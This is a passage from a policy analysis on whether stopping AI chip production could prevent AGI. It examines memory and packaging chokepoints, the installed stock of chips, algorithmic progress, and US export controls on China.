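3. It thins the dies and piles eight or more of them on a base die, which passes data to and from the processor.
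4. It bonds the layers together and tests the stack.

TSMC then packages the chips using a process called CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"). It attaches the logic dies and memory stacks to a wafer that holds the wiring between them, cuts this wafer into units and mounts each unit on a base that connects it to a circuit board. One bad joint at this stage can waste a working processor and eight working memory stacks.

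SK Hynix earned 50 per cent of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 per cent and Micron 18 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Samsung may have taken the lead in the third quarter. 권's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026) reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein, based on Korean export statistics, that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM and SK Hynix $7.6 billion. Both companies are South Korean, and together they supply about five-sixths of the market. Micron is American but has been expanding its plants in Taiwan, according to TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis*.

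*How to Catch a GPU* finds no alternative to TSMC for packaging at comparable scale or yield. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity at about 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026.

### What a limit would spare

Limiting AI chips through high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging would spare other chips much more than limiting them through leading-edge fabs, and buyers of other memory might even benefit.

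Memory makers produce HBM and ordinary DRAM on the same lines, so their shift towards HBM has left less memory for PCs and servers (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026, *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*). World DRAM revenue was 369 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, mainly because of higher prices, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). A ban on HBM would free some production lines to make memory for other customers. SK Hynix already made this switch on a small scale in 2026, when it responded to delays with its HBM4 by moving some capacity to ordinary memory for servers and low-power devices.

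The memory companies would also lose less than their importance to AI suggests. 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, gives third-quarter DRAM revenue of $72.8 billion for Samsung and $55.3 billion for SK Hynix. If Bernstein's estimates are right, HBM brought in about 12 per cent of Samsung's DRAM revenue and 14 per cent of SK Hynix's. The companies could recover part of the lost revenue by selling more ordinary DRAM, though at lower prices. But AI servers also use a lot of ordinary DRAM, and that demand would shrink as fewer servers were installed.

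A limit on all advanced packaging could affect Apple's products as well as AI chips. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Apple and Nvidia together dominate TSMC's advanced processes and packaging. Limiting only packages that contain HBM would mostly spare Apple's products, but businesses that rely on AI would still have to share the chips already installed.

### Shortages since 2024

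AI companies have already faced shortages of packaging and memory for several years. Epoch AI identifies packaging as the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and chip designers ran short of HBM instead. By the second half of 2025, the four largest American designers were using nearly all of the world's supply. Some customers reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV machines.

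Packaging was scarce again in 2026. In July, TSMC's chief executive described CoWoS packaging capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). TSMC has since considered raising the price by 20%, according to Tom's Hardware (*TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*).

When packaging capacity is fully used, losing a tenth of it means roughly a tenth fewer AI chips. Memory is more flexible, because a designer can put less of it on each chip. Nvidia's older H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM, about half as much as the B300. If Nvidia went back to the H200's amount, the same supply of HBM would be enough for about twice as many chips, though each would be worse at running large models.

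Inventories would delay the effect of a limit on memory. Designers buy HBM before packaging begins, and Epoch AI assumes HBM makes up most of the raw materials Nvidia and AMD hold for AI chips. Google and Amazon may also have large stocks. Stored memory is useless without packaging, so a government that wanted quick results would do better to limit packaging.

### How fast TSMC and its rivals can add capacity

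The speed of TSMC's CoWoS expansion is the best guide to how long a replacement would take. The table uses Epoch AI's figures up to 2025 and AsiaAI.FYI's for 2026 and 2028. The 2027 figure is an industry rumour reported in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026).

| Date | CoWoS capacity, wafers a month |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
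| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 (estimate) |
| During 2027 | at least 200,000 (rumoured) |
| By 2028 | 260,000 (planned) |

TSMC's CoWoS capacity will have grown about ninefold in three years, roughly the time it takes to build one fab. Over 2026 alone, TSMC is adding capacity for about 60,000 wafers a month. If it lost every CoWoS line and rebuilt at that pace, it would return to its late 2025 level in a little over a year and reach 130,000 wafers a month in just over two. New equipment takes seven to nine months to arrive, so even a company with an empty building and trained staff would need most of a year to open its first line. Rebuilding could take longer if the staff were gone, or less time if governments funded it as an emergency.

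A halt to chip packaging would have to cover TSMC's competitors as well. TSMC's customers are already turning to Amkor, a packaging specialist, to the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, and to Intel, which has a competing technology called EMIB. The shortage has given these companies a reason to expand, and each production line they open makes TSMC less of a chokepoint.

Stopping the DRAM fabs would make HBM slower to replace, since the industry does not expect major new fabs before 2028, but it would also cut off memory for everything else. If a limit applied only to the stacking lines, the fabs could keep making dies for phones and PCs, but those dies would give a head start to anyone who built new stacking lines.

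### The memory controls on China

Until late 2024, American export rules concentrated on processors, and Chinese companies could still buy huge quantities of HBM. That December, the United States restricted sales of advanced HBM to all of China for the first time, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. The new rules also limited some sales of older types.

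China had a month to stockpile HBM between the announcement of the restrictions and their start. Samsung alone shipped about 7 million stacks there in that month, according to the AI news site The Decoder, which used figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), identified HBM as the bottleneck in Huawei's production of AI chips. The table compares the stockpile with two forecasts of what Chinese companies would make in 2026.

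| Supply | HBM stacks | Enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese stockpile (SemiAnalysis) | 13 million | 1.6 million Huawei Ascend 910C chips |
| Output of CXMT in 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | 2 million | 250,000–300,000 Ascend 910C chips |
| Output of all Chinese companies in 2026 (AI Frontiers) | 7 million | 600,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100 |

CXMT is China's largest DRAM maker. The last row comes from AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*, which gives the figure in dies. However, 7 million dies would be enough for 600,000 chips only if each "die" were a whole stack.

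SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, so a month's warning had given Huawei about an extra year. American companies would probably rush to stockpile in the same way if an international limit were announced in advance.

Chinese companies did later run short of HBM. Reuters reports that they have been buying it through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers have raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 per cent as memory costs made it harder to increase production.

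Even the lower forecast for 2026 may prove too high. In late November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume. The 600,000 chips in the higher forecast would have provided less than 2 per cent of the computing power the world would add in a year at recent growth rates. For a government interested only in AGI, that would still have been enough for many training runs on the scale of GPT-4.

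Huawei has also designed its own types of memory, HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0, which its Ascend 950 series uses instead of standard HBM3, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei is shipping this memory but has not named the manufacturer, so outsiders cannot tell how much more Huawei can get. Even the older HBM2 and HBM2E sell well in China, according to a Morningstar analyst quoted by Digital Today, a South Korean news site.

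CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, by the end of 2026. About 20 to 30 per cent of its output was usable, compared with around 70 per cent at SK Hynix, and its memory performed more like the older HBM3 in tests. Stacking magnifies small differences in quality. If a twelve-layer stack works only when every layer does, a success rate of 97 per cent per layer yields 69 working stacks in a hundred, while 89 per cent yields 25.

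By the same arithmetic, CXMT could improve quickly, since matching SK Hynix's yield would give it nearly three times as many stacks from the same number of wafers. It relies on equipment from Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan, so the US and Japanese governments could slow it down. But Naura and other Chinese toolmakers are developing their own machines for assembling the stacks. China is much closer to replacing its foreign memory suppliers than to replacing ASML, since chip designers are already testing CXMT's HBM3E.

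## The AI chips already installed

Halting production at ASML, TSMC, the memory makers or the packaging plants would leave tens of millions of AI chips in service. Yudkowsky warned in 2021 that algorithms might improve so much that old GPU server farms could run an AGI. If existing chips can already train an AGI, or soon will be able to, stopping production alone will not prevent one.

### How many chips there are

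*How to Catch a GPU*, published in July 2026, estimates from Epoch AI's data that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers, and the remaining 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

Although the paper calls them chips, these are probably H100-equivalents. The Chinese customers' 1.12 million is 5.5 per cent of the total, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at a similar level, just over 5 per cent. The distinction hardly matters for 2025, because the number of physical chips was also about 20 million. Stronger chips such as Google's TPUv7, which has about 2.3 times the computing power of an H100, happened to offset weaker ones such as Google's TPU v5e, which has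 about a fifth.

The number of chips and their computing power in H100 equivalents are now diverging. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. That equals a tenth of the 2025 stock.

Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is weak, and any slowdown may reflect buyers waiting for Nvidia's Rubin chips. If the total stock has grown 2.6-fold since the end of 2025, it is now about 50 million H100-equivalents. The examples below use the end-of-2025 figure, so they understate what the installed chips can do today.

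All these totals are rough. Epoch AI thinks most of its sales estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves out smuggled chips and the unsold chips that Nvidia and other suppliers hold. It also counts chips when the supplier delivers them, which can be months before they are running. The figure of 16 million running at the end of 2025 assumes that installation takes three months. If it takes six, about 12 million were running.

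### Who has them

Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total and almost as many as all Chinese companies, OpenAI and Meta had between them. Most of this capacity was in its own TPUs. The five largest American data-centre operators together held 71 per cent of the world's total, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, so ownership is becoming more concentrated.

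The companies trying to build AGI use less than half of the installed AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025. Anthropic and xAI used less. Google and Meta have more chips than OpenAI, but about half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show. The rest of the world's AI chips run smaller companies' models, image and video generators, biology research and robots. After a production stop, AGI developers could outbid these other users for their chips.

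China may have considerably more AI chips than it has officially bought. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

It is easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is. Epoch AI has identified the data centres that hold about 15 per cent of the stock of AI chips. It looked only for sites large enough to confirm from permits, company documents and satellite images, so most of the other 85 per cent is not deliberately hidden. But *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for even after a thorough search of ownership records.

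### When a production stop would be enough

A stop in production prevents AGI without any control over existing chips only while

S × u × T < C

S is the combined speed of all installed chips, in FLOP per second. The usable share, u, is the fraction of that speed that one developer can put into a training run. T is the length of the run in seconds, and C, which nobody knows, is the total FLOP needed to train an AGI with current methods.

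Suppose a developer has 1 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, or 202,000. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, and roughly twice as many at 8-bit. Chips in a large training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40 per cent of their full speed. The calculation is:

1. S is 20.2 million × 10¹⁵, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP per second.
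2. The usable share u is 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.004.
3. S × u is therefore about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.
4. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²⁶ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁹), or 1.24 million seconds, which is about two weeks.

A single site could have done this almost two years ago. According to Epoch AI, the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis reached 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

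A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP can produce a very capable model. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used less computing than that, and many far less. They included models that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). McCandlish added that people usually overestimate how much computing Anthropic's models need.

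backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a set of comments on LessWrong, notes that the figure includes the training that follows a model's first pass through text. The commenter thinks this is bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large computers, because computers too small for anyone to monitor may soon be enough for dangerous AI, or may be already. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong user, replied that "most" models could leave out the largest, such as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5.

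Nesov is right that the statement sets no upper limit on the compute used to train Anthropic's best models. But even if one of them took ten times as much, 1 per cent of the 2025 stock could complete the training run in less than five months. If today's models fall short of AGI, C must be larger than the compute used to train them, but it could be slightly larger or a million times larger.

The table shows the largest training run each holder could complete in six months, assuming the same speed and 40 per cent use. Some chips are counted twice because OpenAI and Anthropic rent them from companies such as Google.

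| Holder | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Largest run in six months, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with 1 per cent of the stock | 202,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| xAI | about 650,000 | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| Anthropic | probably over 1 million | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | 1.1 × 10²⁸ |
| Chinese companies, with smuggled chips | about 1.8 million | 1.1 × 10²⁸ |
| Google | about 5 million | 3.2 × 10²⁸ |
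| Everyone together | 20.2 million | 1.3 × 10²⁹ |

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With the chips it had at the end of 2025, Google could do more than 60 times as much computation in half a year. Using them all for one run would require linking many data centres and taking chips away from paying customers, so Google's real limit is lower. Even if chip production stopped, the installed chips would allow far larger runs than any company is known to have tried.

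The condition covers only training. A developer also needs chips to run an AGI once it exists, and a fixed stock would limit how many copies could work at once. H100-equivalents may understate new chips' capacity to run an AGI. Capacity to run AI agents, which work through tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### How long the chips would last

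If installed chips failed quickly and nobody could replace them, a production stop would eventually eliminate the existing stock too. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) contains one of the few public records of chip failures. It covers every interruption during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and faulty high-bandwidth memory caused another 72.

If each of these faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9 per cent of its chips a year. The true loss was probably lower, since a restart or repair fixes some faults. But these chips were fairly new, and failures could become more common with age. A loss of 10 per cent a year is a reasonable assumption for the first few years after a stop, but only a guess for later years.

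The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of it was less than a year old at year's end. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals, partly because many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service.

A chip's life can also be measured by how long it takes for something better to replace it. Epoch AI looked at leading AI chips starting with Nvidia's V100, released in 2017. Typically, 3.9 years passed between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. For all notable AI models, including smaller ones, the typical figure was about two years.

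Companies replace their AI chips after a few years because new ones do more work for the same money and electricity. The energy efficiency of leading chips improves by about 40 per cent a year, so an owner with a limited power supply has good reason to replace old ones. If nobody made new chips, that reason would disappear. Owners would keep old chips running, repair more of them and take parts from those that failed, so chips would probably stay in use longer than they do now.

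### Better methods on the same chips

Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same result with less computing, so C falls every year. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that methods become about six times as efficient each year. According to Epoch AI, their framework combines many tests into one scale of ability, then uses statistics to separate the effect of more training compute from that of better software.

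Effective compute is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If a share d of the chips fails each year and methods improve by a factor of a, effective compute grows each year by a factor of

(1 − d) × a

If 10 per cent of chips were lost each year and methods improved sixfold, effective compute would grow by a factor of 0.9 × 6, or 5.4, a year without any new chips. After three years it would be about 157 times as large. It would shrink only if methods improved less than about 1.11-fold a year, since 0.9 × 1.11 is about 1.

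Faster chip failure would make little difference. If 30 per cent of chips failed every year, effective compute would still grow 4.2-fold annually, and annual progress of 1.43-fold would be enough to keep it from falling. The result depends more on the estimate of sixfold annual progress. If progress were threefold, effective compute would grow 2.7-fold in a year and about 20-fold in three years.

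The condition for a production stop therefore becomes stricter with time. After t years it is

S × (1 − d)ᵗ × u × T < C ÷ aᵗ

A stop that is enough at first can cease to be enough later without anyone making a single chip.

The recent record of AI companies supports a high value for a. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the dominant source of recent growth in model capabilities. As Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan can see data that outsiders cannot. McCandlish's statement also supports a high value, because Anthropic's models kept improving while most stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP.

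Stopping the supply of new chips could even free some engineering effort to find better methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that engineers have to work hard just to keep chips busy as chips get faster and clusters get larger. This work doesn't show up as improved efficiency, because a company may use the same share of its chips' speed before and after. With a fixed set of chips, engineers would have less of this work to do.

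A forum post, *What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?*, discussed whether a 95 per cent cut in production for a few years would affect AI at all, and included a guess that it would delay AI by a few months or a year. The growth rates above imply a similar delay of about ten months, if the cut lasted three years, no chips failed and methods kept improving sixfold a year. One reader objected that Nvidia would in effect have to stop being a business, and that any company that ignored the cut would profit enormously.

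### Whether better methods need more chips

These calculations assume that methods improve at the same pace whatever happens to the supply of chips. But researchers find better methods by training trial models and comparing the results, which takes computing power. They have had much more of it every year, and past progress might owe as much to that growth as to their ideas.

If the stock of AI chips grows as fast as quarterly sales, which double every nine months, it will double four times in three years. A three-year stop would therefore leave the world with about 1/16 of the computing power it would otherwise have, or about 1/22 if a tenth of the chips failed each year.

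How much this matters can be worked out for an extreme case. Suppose that experiments are the only source of better methods, that twice as much computing buys twice as many useful experiments, and that each improvement takes more experiments than the last. Suppose also that sixfold progress is exactly what a 2.6-fold annual growth in hardware can sustain. After a stop, methods would then improve by a total factor of

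A = (1 + R × ln h)^(ln a ÷ ln h)

Here h is the factor by which hardware grew each year before the stop, 2.6, and a is the factor by which methods improved each year, 6. R is the computing done since the stop, measured in years of work by the full original stock of chips. If 10 per cent of chips fail each year, R is about 2.6 after three years. Methods would by then have improved about 10-fold, compared with 216-fold at the old pace.

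The table shows effective compute as a multiple of its level when production stops.

| Years after the stop | Methods keep improving sixfold a year | Methods depend entirely on experiments | No stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 16 |
| 2 | 29 | 5.3 | 240 |
| 3 | 157 | 7.5 | 3,800 |

If progress depends entirely on experiments, the world would take three years after a production stop to gain what it would otherwise gain in nine months. Effective compute would peak at about 13 times its starting level after nine years and then decline, as chips failed faster than methods improved. In this case, the stop could hold AI permanently below the level it would otherwise reach in about a year.

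How long a stop could work depends on which assumption is right. The next table shows how long it would be before a company with Google's 5 million H100-equivalents could start a six-month training run that produced an AGI.

| FLOP needed with current methods | Methods keep improving sixfold a year | Methods depend entirely on experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | At once | At once |
| 10²⁹ | 8 months | 13 months |
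| 10³⁰ | 2 years | Never |
| 10³¹ | 3 years and 5 months | Never |

If Google's stock of AI chips has grown as fast as the world's since the end of 2025, the company could reach 10³⁰ FLOP after six or seven years even in the extreme case, so "never" may not hold. A stop imposed a year earlier would have prevented this.

Studies from 2025 disagree about how much computing algorithmic progress requires. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of MIRI catalogued 36 algorithmic innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Barnett estimated how much computing each took to develop and found that researchers could have developed half of the innovations even if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s. Barnett concluded that limits on computing alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

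This is strong evidence against the extreme case, because eight H100s are a negligible part of the installed stock. But the same study found that the computing required for the more demanding innovations doubled every year. The most important innovations may also be in the other half of the list. And a small experiment cannot show whether an idea still works in a very large model.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the gains from better algorithms depend heavily on scale. Tests of well-known innovations on small models explained only a small part of the gains that earlier work had attributed to algorithms between 2012 and 2023. Most of the gains the paper could account for came from the move to the transformer, whose advantage over the older type of network grows with the size of the training run. For small models, methods had improved much more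 slowly than people had assumed.

If that holds for future innovations, a production stop would slow progress in two ways. Researchers would run fewer large experiments, and some gains from better methods would never appear because no one could train a large enough model. The sixfold estimate comes from years when training runs were growing quickly, so it may be too high if they can no longer grow that quickly. The existing stock of chips would still allow runs many times larger than today's.

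Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to study whether more research work could make up for a shortage of computing power. Their simpler model suggested that it could, but a second model, which accounted for the need for useful experiments to grow along with the best AI systems, suggested that it could not. The data could not settle which model was better.

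The question matters more now because AI does a growing share of the research. If researchers and AI agents can substitute for experiments, installed chips could supply the agents and progress might continue at nearly its old pace. If they can't, extra agents would mostly wait for experimental results. *My picture of the present in AI* takes a middle position, guessing that AI makes engineering work at the leading companies 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, partly because experiments also need computing.

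The best evidence from 2026 on how much AI speeds up AI research is mostly secret. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, studied this speedup at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Even people who saw the removed evidence could interpret much of it in several ways.

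AI companies' spending suggests that they consider computing essential. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI finds that the company's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. Kaplan, who credits methods with most of the recent gains, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But a lot of this money pays for serving customers, so total spending is weak evidence of how much experiments depend on computing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing among uses, which would help outsiders judge how much a shortage would slow research.

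That division matters because a company short of chips could change it. Suppose a developer is using a fifth of its chips for experiments when chip production stops, and then switches the rest to experiments too. In the extreme case, where methods depend entirely on experiments, its methods would improve about 130-fold in three years instead of 10-fold. The developer would lose its income from customers, which a private company could hardly afford. A government running its own AGI project might accept that loss, and control over the chip factories would not let anyone prevent the switch.

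## Export controls on China as a test of chokepoint control

Governments have made only one sustained attempt to use these chokepoints. Since 2019 the United States and its allies have kept a growing list of chips and chipmaking machines from China. They want to slow China and protect their own lead in AI, so the controls do nothing to stop AGI development elsewhere. But a worldwide stop would need restrictions on many of the same suppliers, and the past seven years are the best evidence of how well such restrictions work.

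### What China could no longer buy

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that in 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy US pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of the most capable AI chips, and of the equipment for making advanced chips, to all of China. It also barred Americans from helping Chinese fabs produce advanced chips. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips that met the rules, and the department restricted those too a year later.

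American rules alone left Chinese fabs free to buy Dutch and Japanese machines. In January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reportedly agreed informally to restrict some of these sales. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute (AEI) report by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres, describes what followed.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The Netherlands withholds EUV machines |
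| October 2022 | The United States restricts advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| January 2024 | Dutch limits on some DUV machines take effect |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands extends its limits to more immersion scanners and to measuring equipment |
| December 2024 | The United States adds high-bandwidth memory, more tools, and software that adapts DUV machines for multi-patterning |
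| December 2025 | President Trump agrees to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China for a quarter of the proceeds |
| November 2026 | The United States requires licences for AI chips in overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies |

Chinese companies used the gaps between these dates to stock up. In 2024, Chinese companies, including the country's leading chipmaker, SMIC, bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest allied suppliers, according to CNAS. That was 66 per cent more than in 2022, when the controls began.

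Most of the DUV purchases were legal. The rules ban sales of only the most advanced immersion scanners to all of China, and ban sales of older models only to named companies and plants. Other companies can still buy the older models, and officials often have to rely on what the buyer says it will make. AEI estimates that Chinese buyers took 70 per cent of the immersion scanners ASML sold in 2024, or about 90 of 129. China's own toolmakers plan to build about five a year, so they would need about 18 years to match the 2024 purchases.

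### Making advanced chips with DUV machines

The EUV ban has held. China has no known EUV machine in production, only a prototype. But SMIC made and sold 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without EUV, using DUV immersion scanners and multi-patterning.

A DUV scanner cannot print very fine lines close together, but it can print them far apart and fill in the gaps later. In a simple version of multi-patterning, the fab works as follows:

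1. It prints every fourth line of the pattern, so that the gaps are wide enough for the scanner.
2. It etches these lines into a protective film on the wafer.
3. It applies fresh photoresist, shifts the pattern sideways by one line and prints again.
4. It repeats the process until all the lines are in place, then etches the finished pattern into the chip.

One DUV exposure can print structures of about 43 nanometres. Four interleaved exposures can print structures of about 11 nanometres, slightly finer than the 12 nanometres a standard EUV machine prints in a single exposure. But each exposure has to line up with the others to within a few nanometres, and a small error in any of them can ruin the chip.

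AEI counts more than 80 lithography steps in a 7-nanometre chip. About a dozen of the layers are fine enough to need two to four DUV passes each. The effect on yield, the share of chips that work, follows from

Y = pⁿ

where p is the share of chips that survive one critical pass and n is the number of such passes. With twelve critical layers and four passes each, n is 48. If p is 96.7 per cent, only 20 per cent of the chips work. An EUV machine with the same success rate would need twelve passes, and 67 per cent would work. The formula leaves out every other source of defects.

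AEI's lowest yield figure for SMIC's 5-nanometre process, which is still in development, is also 20 per cent. AEI says the process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent. If that is the cost per wafer, and if 60 per cent of TSMC's chips work, then at a 20 per cent yield each working SMIC chip costs more than four times as much as a TSMC one. No commercial chipmaker with access to EUV would choose this process, but SMIC and its main customer, Huawei, have accepted the expense.

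Multi-patterning also takes up machine time. AEI estimates that Chinese fabs need 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC.

### How much China makes

China makes far fewer advanced chips than the countries that withhold chipmaking machines from it. AEI estimates its capacity at 1 to 2 per cent of the US-led industry's. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025, but most of them used silicon that TSMC had made before US sanctions cut Huawei off. Huawei is aiming for 1.6 million logic dies in 2026, enough for about 800,000 of its two-die Ascend 910C chips. SMIC will have to make more of these dies as Huawei's stockpile of TSMC silicon runs out.

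AEI is confident that China has enough scanners for this, and the arithmetic supports it:

1. A scanner that exposes 275 wafers an hour and never stops makes about 2.4 million passes a year.
2. If a dozen of a chip's 80 layers need four passes and the rest need one, each wafer takes 116 passes.
3. Suppose 80 large AI dies fit on a wafer and only 20 per cent work. Each wafer then provides 16 good dies.
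4. Huawei's 1.6 million dies would take 100,000 wafers, or 11.6 million passes.
5. Five scanners could do that running nonstop, and about ten could do it at half speed.

China has more than 300 scanners, most of which probably make memory and ordinary chips for phones, cars and appliances. In practice, Huawei's output this year would require more than ten, because a fab cannot devote its best machines to a single product and has to deal with breakdowns. But even if it required 50, the shortage of high-bandwidth memory would be a tighter limit than the number of scanners.

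AEI also calculates that the scanners China bought in 2024 could support several million 7-nanometre wafers a year. Ninety machines making 2.4 million passes each would make 216 million passes a year, enough for fewer than 2 million wafers if the immersion scanners print every layer. The higher figure is possible only if fabs print the coarser layers on other machines, as they often do. Either way, China could make many more AI chips once it has the memory and packaging for them.

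### Smuggled chips and rented computing

Chinese companies get most of their AI computing power from foreign chips. By Epoch AI's middle estimate, smugglers alone have brought in more computing power than all Chinese chipmakers are likely to produce in 2026.

AI chips are easier to smuggle than lithography machines because a server full of them fits in an ordinary crate and passes through several resellers before it reaches its user. The manufacturer may not know where the server ends up. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, December 2026).

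A Chinese company can also use foreign chips without importing any, by renting a data centre in another country and using it over the internet. Until recently, the export rules applied to where a chip went and who bought it, so this was usually legal. Estimates of the chips Chinese companies own don't include rented chips, so they understate how much computing power the companies can use.

The US government introduced a rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" on 16 November 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026) that data centres now need a licence for advanced AI chips if they supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. China's foreign ministry called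 the rule economic coercion.

Enforcing the rule will be harder than checking a shipment, because the government would have to know who is using the chips at any given time. An official can look up who owns a data centre, but the owner may rent its computers to a company that rents them to someone else, and a customer can move to another provider within days.

### The effect on Chinese AI companies

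The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, a small gap given that Chinese companies have perhaps a tenth of the world's AI computing power. This suggests that the controls have hindered Chinese chip production much more than Chinese models.

One reason is that following takes fewer resources than leading. A company that is six months behind can read about methods that worked elsewhere and skip experiments that failed. It can also train its model on a more advanced model's answers, which is called distillation. These advantages would shrink if the leading companies stopped, because followers would have nothing new to learn from them. The narrow gap is therefore weak evidence that a country with few chips could reach AGI alone.

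The chip shortage limits Chinese companies more in serving models than in training them. AEI argues that they lack the computing power to serve their models to customers around the world. A company can train a good model on a modest number of chips but needs many more to run it for millions of people.

According to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026), the Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it entirely loses access to the overseas data centres it rents. If that is right, the rule on remote access could slow the company more than any earlier control did.

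Nobody knows how advanced Chinese models would be without the controls. Chinese companies also differ from American ones in funding, staff and access to data. Some of the controls are too recent to have had their full effect, since AI developers were still using stockpiled chips and memory in 2025.

### The MATCH Act

US lawmakers from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, in both houses of Congress on 2 April 2026 to close the gap in the DUV rules. The sponsors want to keep adversaries from buying "chokepoint" equipment they cannot build themselves, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*.

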